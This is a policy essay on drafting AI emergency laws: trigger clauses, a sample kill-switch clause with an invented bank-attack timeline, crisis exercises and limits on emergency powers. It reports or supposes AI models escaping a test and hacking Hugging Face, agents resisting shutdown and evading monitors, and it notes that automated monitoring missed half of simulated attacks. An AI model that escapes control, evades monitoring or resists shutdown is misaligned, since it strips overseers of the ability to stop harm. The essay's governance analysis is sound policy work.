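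People can learn about some dangers of frontier AI before it is widely adopted, but others may become clear only through wide use. OpenAI's models escaped from a test before they hacked Hugging Face, so people learned of that danger without wide adoption. Effects on students or on users' mental health may appear only after millions of people have used a model for months. This favors strict early rules for irreversible dangers that testers can find in a laboratory. It also favors fairly free use, with good reporting, where harm is easy to stop.

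### What early rules can cost

Early rules can do lasting harm. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind when it passed the Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on British roads carrying a red flag. It dropped the flag in 1878 but still required the person on foot for light motor vehicles until 1896, after French and German companies had started selling cars. A legislature that wrote detailed rules for today's AI agents could make the same kind of mistake.

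Rules can also protect large companies. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites soon used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for their EU visitors. They tended to drop the smaller vendors, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the apps that disappeared may have deserved to because they misused people's data, but it is harder to argue that the fall in new apps did no harm.

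The effects can spread beyond the companies a rule targets. In the early 1990s, American courts faced a wave of lawsuits over faulty jaw and breast implants, and companies that supplied materials for all sorts of implants began to leave the market. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of implants fell by about a third. Congress protected most suppliers from such lawsuits in 1998. Nobody can count whatever devices patients lost because inventors didn't develop them in the meantime.

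A weak law may also do political harm by preventing a stronger one, as Hashim warned about Anthropic's draft bill. In the sum, such a law would have a low cost c but also a small effect e.

These drawbacks are a good reason to wait when a rule would prescribe particular methods, burden small companies or slow useful products, especially if the harm it prevents is reversible. They are a much weaker reason to delay reporting requirements for a few very large developers. The examples also don't involve harm that might have been irreversible, so they are better evidence of a rule's drawbacks than of the harm from not having it.

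### Buying the information with a pilot

If a crisis has a 5% chance of happening each year, the average wait for one is 20 years, and the first one causes a loss of at least 100 points. A pilot can provide some of the information a crisis would, but sooner and with a much smaller loss.

Suppose nobody knows whether the rule in the example would cut the chance of a crisis by 80% or by 20%, and the two are equally likely. Adopting it early gains about 4.4 points a year if the cut is 80% and loses about 1.8 points a year if it is 20%. A government that adopts the rule without testing it can therefore expect an average gain of about 1.3 points a year.

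Now suppose the government first runs a one-year pilot with two of the five developers. Running the pilot uses 0.5 points, and leaving the other three developers without the rule for a year loses about 0.8 more. If the pilot's result is always right, the government adopts the rule only when it works well, and can expect about 2.2 points a year. At a gain of 0.9 points a year, it recovers the roughly 1.3 points in less than a year and a half.

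Real pilots are less accurate. If the result is right only 80% of the time, the gain falls to 0.3 points a year and the pilot takes more than four years to break even. By then the models may have changed so much that the result no longer applies. In that case, it would probably be better to adopt the rule at once and correct it later, provided the legislature did correct it.

A pilot can also be worthwhile for people who would otherwise prefer to wait. If the yearly chance of a crisis is 3%, adopting the untested rule loses about 0.9 points a year compared with waiting, but the better version of the rule would gain about as much, and an accurate pilot would find it half the time. The pilot would lose about 0.9 points in total, which the expected gain would make up in about two years. People can therefore support the same pilot whether they think the danger is small or large.

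The benefit is smaller for mechanisms that a government can only rehearse, because a rehearsal cannot measure the rule's effect, e. A rehearsal can still keep a government from adopting a limit in the weeks after a disaster and only then discovering that nobody can check it.

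## Preparing rules that only a crisis is likely to pass

A small trial cannot show the effect of a worldwide limit on AI training, and the governments and companies with the most to lose can block such a limit. Its supporters can still do most of the work before a crisis. They need to draft the text, find someone to administer it, rehearse the parts that a few participants can practice, and choose what would trigger the rule. They also need to set limits on the new powers and have investigators who can quickly establish whether AI caused an event. The same steps suit emergency powers over AI models.

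Without a prepared law, officials resort to what the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* calls "ad hoc legal contortions", such as the export controls they used against Anthropic in June 2026.

### Drafting the text and choosing an administrator

In April 2008, five months before Lehman Brothers collapsed, US Treasury staff wrote a memo known as the "Break the Glass" plan. It compared ways to rescue the banks, including buying their bad mortgage assets or their shares. In September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill to spend $700 billion on the mortgage assets. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm observes that a short draft like this can set the terms of a negotiation.

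The Treasury's 2008 bailout bill would have barred courts from reviewing the department's decisions. Congress added court review and oversight bodies, released the money in stages, and passed the law on 3 October. The final text was broad enough for the Treasury to switch to buying bank shares within two weeks. A draft limit on AI training should likewise set its purpose and safeguards but leave room to change the method.

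Chatham House recommends that governments settle the main obligations and wording of a treaty in advance and write it in modules, so that negotiators can use the parts that fit the crisis. A cyberattack might justify the module on inspecting data centers but not the one on biological research.

Having a draft ready lets legislators introduce a bill quickly, but it does not ensure that the bill passes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported on 23 July that its sponsors were introducing it days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. Four months later, its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, still wanted Congress to pass the shutdown powers before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

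The draft also has to name an administrator. Chatham House favors giving the national AI safety institutes a formal role in crises because they already know the models and the companies. But developers may be less open with an institute that can shut them down. It would be safer if the institute established the facts and another agency gave the orders. Both bodies need money and named deputies in advance, since an agency cannot hire and train a technical team in the week of an attack.

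### What crisis exercises have found

The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, ran one of the few AI crisis exercises with a published design. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same two-hour scenario over two months beginning in spring 2025. Across the four runs, 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US government officials, played senior national security officials advising the president.

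In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that were spreading around the world outside anyone's control.

The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and mobilized against China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They could not easily do both, but they found some steps that made sense either way, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

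All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. All four also wanted a back-channel to China about rogue AI. In one run, participants pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the phone and computer networks that officials needed to coordinate a response.

The exercise was designed to generate ideas, so it cannot show that any of these measures would work. The facilitators also chose the scenario, and a different one might have produced a different list. Smith and colleagues propose giving later groups a way to trace the attack, which would test whether better evidence leads to better decisions. Organizers could run a similar test of a draft law by giving it to half the groups and comparing how long each half took to decide and what mistakes they made.

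American officials and companies had already practiced together in June 2024, when the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, held an exercise at Microsoft's offices (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). Participants concluded that an attack on an AI system would need a different response from an ordinary hack. In *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that members of the House practiced responding to Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. That scenario probably gave them less practice at working out who had attacked, the question that divided RAND's participants.

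AI companies are also preparing for a crisis, and much of their planning concerns how to educate members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that would follow. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives expect the first catastrophe to be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Neither company has published results.

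### Choosing a trigger

Congress would still have to pass a prepared draft after the disaster. A trigger clause avoids that delay because legislators adopt it beforehand and it takes effect only when a stated event or measurement occurs. It may also meet less resistance from companies that think the trigger is unlikely to occur. Suppose a rule would cost a company $100 million a year once in force, and the company sees a 1% chance of the trigger occurring in the next year. Its expected cost for that year is at most $1 million. People who think a disaster is likely can support the same clause.

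| Trigger | How people could game it | How officials could miss it | What could set it off falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability, such as a score on a hacking test | A developer trains the model to score just below the line | The test leaves out the dangerous ability | The model does well on the test but could not do the same in a real attack |
| Incident, such as ten deaths | A company disputes the damage or calls the event a test | Nobody discovers AI's role | Investigators blame a model for something a person did |
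| Official declaration | Companies lobby the official | The official fears embarrassment or economic harm | The official acts on weak evidence or wants to punish a company |

Only a capability trigger or a declaration can take effect before anyone is hurt. An incident is harder for a government to fake, but an incident trigger depends on someone noticing the incident. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time.

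The order against Anthropic in June shows the weakness of a declaration without a written standard. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the two sides disagreed about the basic facts. The former White House adviser David Sacks said a way around the model's safeguards had made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic said the workaround exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. CEPA, a Washington policy institute, adds that the government had reviewed and cleared the model before its launch. Even if the two sides had agreed on the facts, they would have had no written standard for judging whether the order was justified.

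The AI Kill Switch Act would require both an incident and a declaration before a shutdown. The Homeland Security secretary could order one after determining that a model had caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, resisted a shutdown, hidden something from its monitors, or escaped control. The Act sets no minimum harm for concealment, so a trivial case could qualify, although the order would have to be proportionate.

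The bill also excludes events during "structured testing". OpenAI could have argued that this exclusion applied to the Hugging Face hack, which began during a test. The bill covers only companies that offer the technology to others and earned $500 million from it in the previous year. On a narrow reading, that would leave out a new or unreleased model.

Requiring two agencies to agree would reduce false alarms. Suppose a qualifying event has a 5% chance of occurring each year, and a single agency recognizes 90% of such events but also falsely declares one in 4% of the years without one. Nearly half of its declarations would be false. If two such agencies judged independently and both had to agree, fewer than 4% of declarations would be false, but they would miss 19% of real events instead of 10%. Much of this benefit would disappear if the same president could tell both agencies what to conclude.

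### A sample clause and an invented incident

The sample clause below would suspend one model first and then briefly limit training by all American frontier developers.

1. This clause applies if an AI model does harm that neither its developer nor its user intended. The harm must include ten deaths or $100 million in damage, or agents running on the model must continue for 24 hours after the developer tries to stop them. Harm during a test counts if the model has left the test environment.
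2. Within 72 hours of the first report, the heads of two named agencies must each state in writing whether the event probably meets these conditions. Both must say yes before either can give an order.
3. They may then suspend the model for up to 14 days, except at essential services that have no substitute.
4. If an independent panel confirms the finding within those 14 days, no frontier developer may start a training run larger than its largest so far for the next 180 days. Otherwise all orders end.
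5. Any company under an order may go to court, which must rule within ten days.
6. The limit ends early if the panel withdraws its finding. Only a new law can extend it.

| Time | What happens | Effect under the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Payments fail at four banks, which suspect a criminal gang | None |
| Hour 5 | One bank finds AI agents in its network and reports them | The 72-hour deadline starts |
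| Hour 9 | The developer recognizes its model and closes the agents' accounts | The 24-hour period starts |
| Hour 20 | The agents return on accounts opened with stolen identities, and damage estimates range from $40 million to $250 million | None, because the damage is uncertain |
| Hour 33 | The agents are still running | The event meets the conditions |
| Hour 50 | Both agency heads sign | The developer suspends the model, except at two hospital groups |
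| Day 15 | The panel confirms the finding | The training limit begins |
| Month 2 | Another developer sues | The court upholds the limit nine days later |
| Month 4 | Investigators learn that a former bank contractor sent the agents | The panel keeps its finding by two votes to one, because the agents ignored the contractor's order to stop |
| Month 7 | Congress has held hearings but passed nothing | The limit ends |

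The 24-hour condition was useful because server records gave an exact time, whereas the damage estimates were too uncertain to act on. But the developer suspended the model 41 hours after first trying to stop the agents. Letting one official order a one-day suspension would shorten that delay but make the power easier to abuse.

The panel's split vote reveals a drafting mistake that is better found in a rehearsal than in court. The contractor intended the break-in but not what followed, and the clause does not specify whether intending the break-in is enough.

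The clause also works only if the developer can cut the agents off. If the agents had stolen the model's weights and were running their own copy, the suspension would have cut off the developer's customers but not the agents. Officials would have needed cloud companies to find the servers running the copy and shut them down.

The training limit is the hardest part to defend, because a smaller existing model caused the damage. The clause should require the panel to explain why a larger model would probably be more dangerous. The limit would also bind only American developers. An international version could take effect once the United States, China and other necessary governments had each confirmed the same event, so that none had to stop alone.

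### Tracing the harm to an AI system

Investigators have to determine whether AI was involved, whether it did what someone told it to do, and whether the harm would have happened without it. The answers can be complicated. Curi describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial companies in which the attacker allegedly used tools built on Chinese models to steal customers' data and then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it. A law that held "the model responsible" to account would first need to define which model that was.

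The easiest preparation is to require developers and cloud companies to keep records of AI agents' activity for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, and to allow them to share those records with investigators immediately. A standing team could publish what it knows one day, three days and a month after an incident, stating its confidence each time. Early orders should include only steps that make sense no matter who is responsible.

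The team should be independent of the agency that gives the orders. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates plane crashes, and a separate agency regulates airlines. The US government dissolved a similar board for major cyberattacks in January 2025, in the middle of an investigation.

Governments may also distrust each other's findings. Chatham House recommends joint investigations and cites a case from December 2024, when Britain and the EU jointly blamed Russia for a cyber threat. Allies can do this fairly easily, but a worldwide limit would need findings that both China and the United States accepted. Their investigators should therefore practice on an invented case first.

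### Limiting the powers in advance

A ready proposal can do harm if nobody checks whether it fits the crisis. President Bush signed the PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Gabsherm notes that surveillance proposals already waiting for political support formed the core of the act. A House committee had unanimously approved a narrower bill, but House leaders substituted a new text shortly before the vote, and few members had time to read it.

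One provision let investigators search a home and tell the owner later. It covered ordinary federal crimes as well as terrorism, and Congress gave it no expiry date. In fiscal year 2013, investigators made about 11,000 requests to use or extend this power, and only 51 concerned terrorism. To prevent this, drafters should note beside each provision which failure it would correct. After a crisis, legislators can then delete the provisions that address failures other than the one that occurred.

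Sunset clauses have a mixed record. Congress set 16 of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. But the Treasury's power to make new commitments under the bank rescue ended in October 2010 as planned. The rescue was unpopular and the panic had passed, whereas security agencies had come to rely on their new powers. An expiry date therefore gives weaker protection when an agency will want to keep the power.

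Legislative review has worked less well when a power continues by default. A 1976 law required Congress to consider every six months whether to end each national emergency. Congress did not vote on ending one until 2019, when it passed a resolution that President Trump vetoed. An AI emergency order should instead expire unless legislators vote to continue it.

Courts can act quickly if they know what the government is doing. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. But from 2006 the government secretly relied on the PATRIOT Act to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned of this in 2013, and an appeals court found in 2015 that the law had never authorized it. A government oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference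 to an investigation.

The AI Kill Switch Act would need changes to meet these standards. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could then go to a federal appeals court, but the court would have no deadline to rule, and the order would have no expiry date. Defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day. The July draft of the FRONTIER Act is a better model because its orders expired after 45 or 90 days.

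### Chatham House's recommendations in late 2026

| Recommendation | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made treaty texts | MIRI's draft agreement for a halt | A public draft from any major government |
| Crisis mandates for safety institutes | Institutes that test models, alone and together | A law giving the American institute a role in emergencies |
| Shutdown procedures | Companies' own alarms and pauses | A federal duty to have them |
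| Back-channels | The US–China channel agreed in September | Public evidence that it works under pressure |

Drafting a treaty takes few resources, and Chatham House is right that governments can discuss a draft without promising to sign it. Chatham House would leave difficult questions about enforcement and sovereignty until later. That approach worked for the refrigerant gases that governments added to the Montreal Protocol, because the treaty already had rules for compliance. There is no such treaty to which governments could add an AI limit, so its drafters should start with enforcement.

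Shutdown procedures have advanced furthest, mostly inside companies. Axios reports that OpenAI staff must now pause an agent's activity after an alarm unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But a model that runs on many computers has no single off switch, and developers have no switch for copies outside their control.

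The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) warns that compulsory kill switches could cause a disaster. Turning off a model that runs hospital or power systems could indeed hurt people. The AI Kill Switch Act directs officials to consider this risk and the option of moving such services to a backup or an earlier version. Companies should rehearse that move with real customers, since an untested backup may also fail.

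The US–China back-channel now mainly needs practice. Chatham House also wants emergency powers that take effect automatically under stated conditions. Automatic activation is reasonable for preserving records or opening a hotline, but a person should still have to examine the evidence and sign the order before a widely used model is shut down.

### Objections to planning for a disaster

Some people find it distasteful to draft a law that can pass only after a disaster, but doing so does not mean hoping for one, just as planning hospital beds for an earthquake does not. However, a disaster would help the law's advocates win their argument, while an earthquake gives the hospital planner no such benefit. An advocacy group can guard against this incentive by supporting measures that would prevent the crisis, even if they also make its preferred law less likely to pass.

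Exploiting fear is a more serious concern, because frightened people may accept powers they would otherwise reject. Fear of AI is already widespread. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. Advocates can reduce this risk of exploitation by publishing their drafts now, while critics have time to respond, and by stating which events would not justify them. If a person using ordinary software causes the next bank failure, supporters of a training limit should say that the failure does not help their case.

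Advocates who follow this rule may be at a disadvantage to people who don't. Companies are preparing their own proposals privately, and gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists. But publication also has a practical advantage, because legislative staff who have already read a draft and its criticisms can use it sooner than one that arrives during the crisis.

Preparing for a crisis can also distract people from the many measures they could pass now without one. Congress could require companies to keep records of agents' activity, or fund investigators, without agreeing on a worldwide limit. A group with ten staff might assign one or two to the emergency draft and the rest to such measures. If members of Congress begin to support part of the draft before a crisis, the group should try to pass that part at once.
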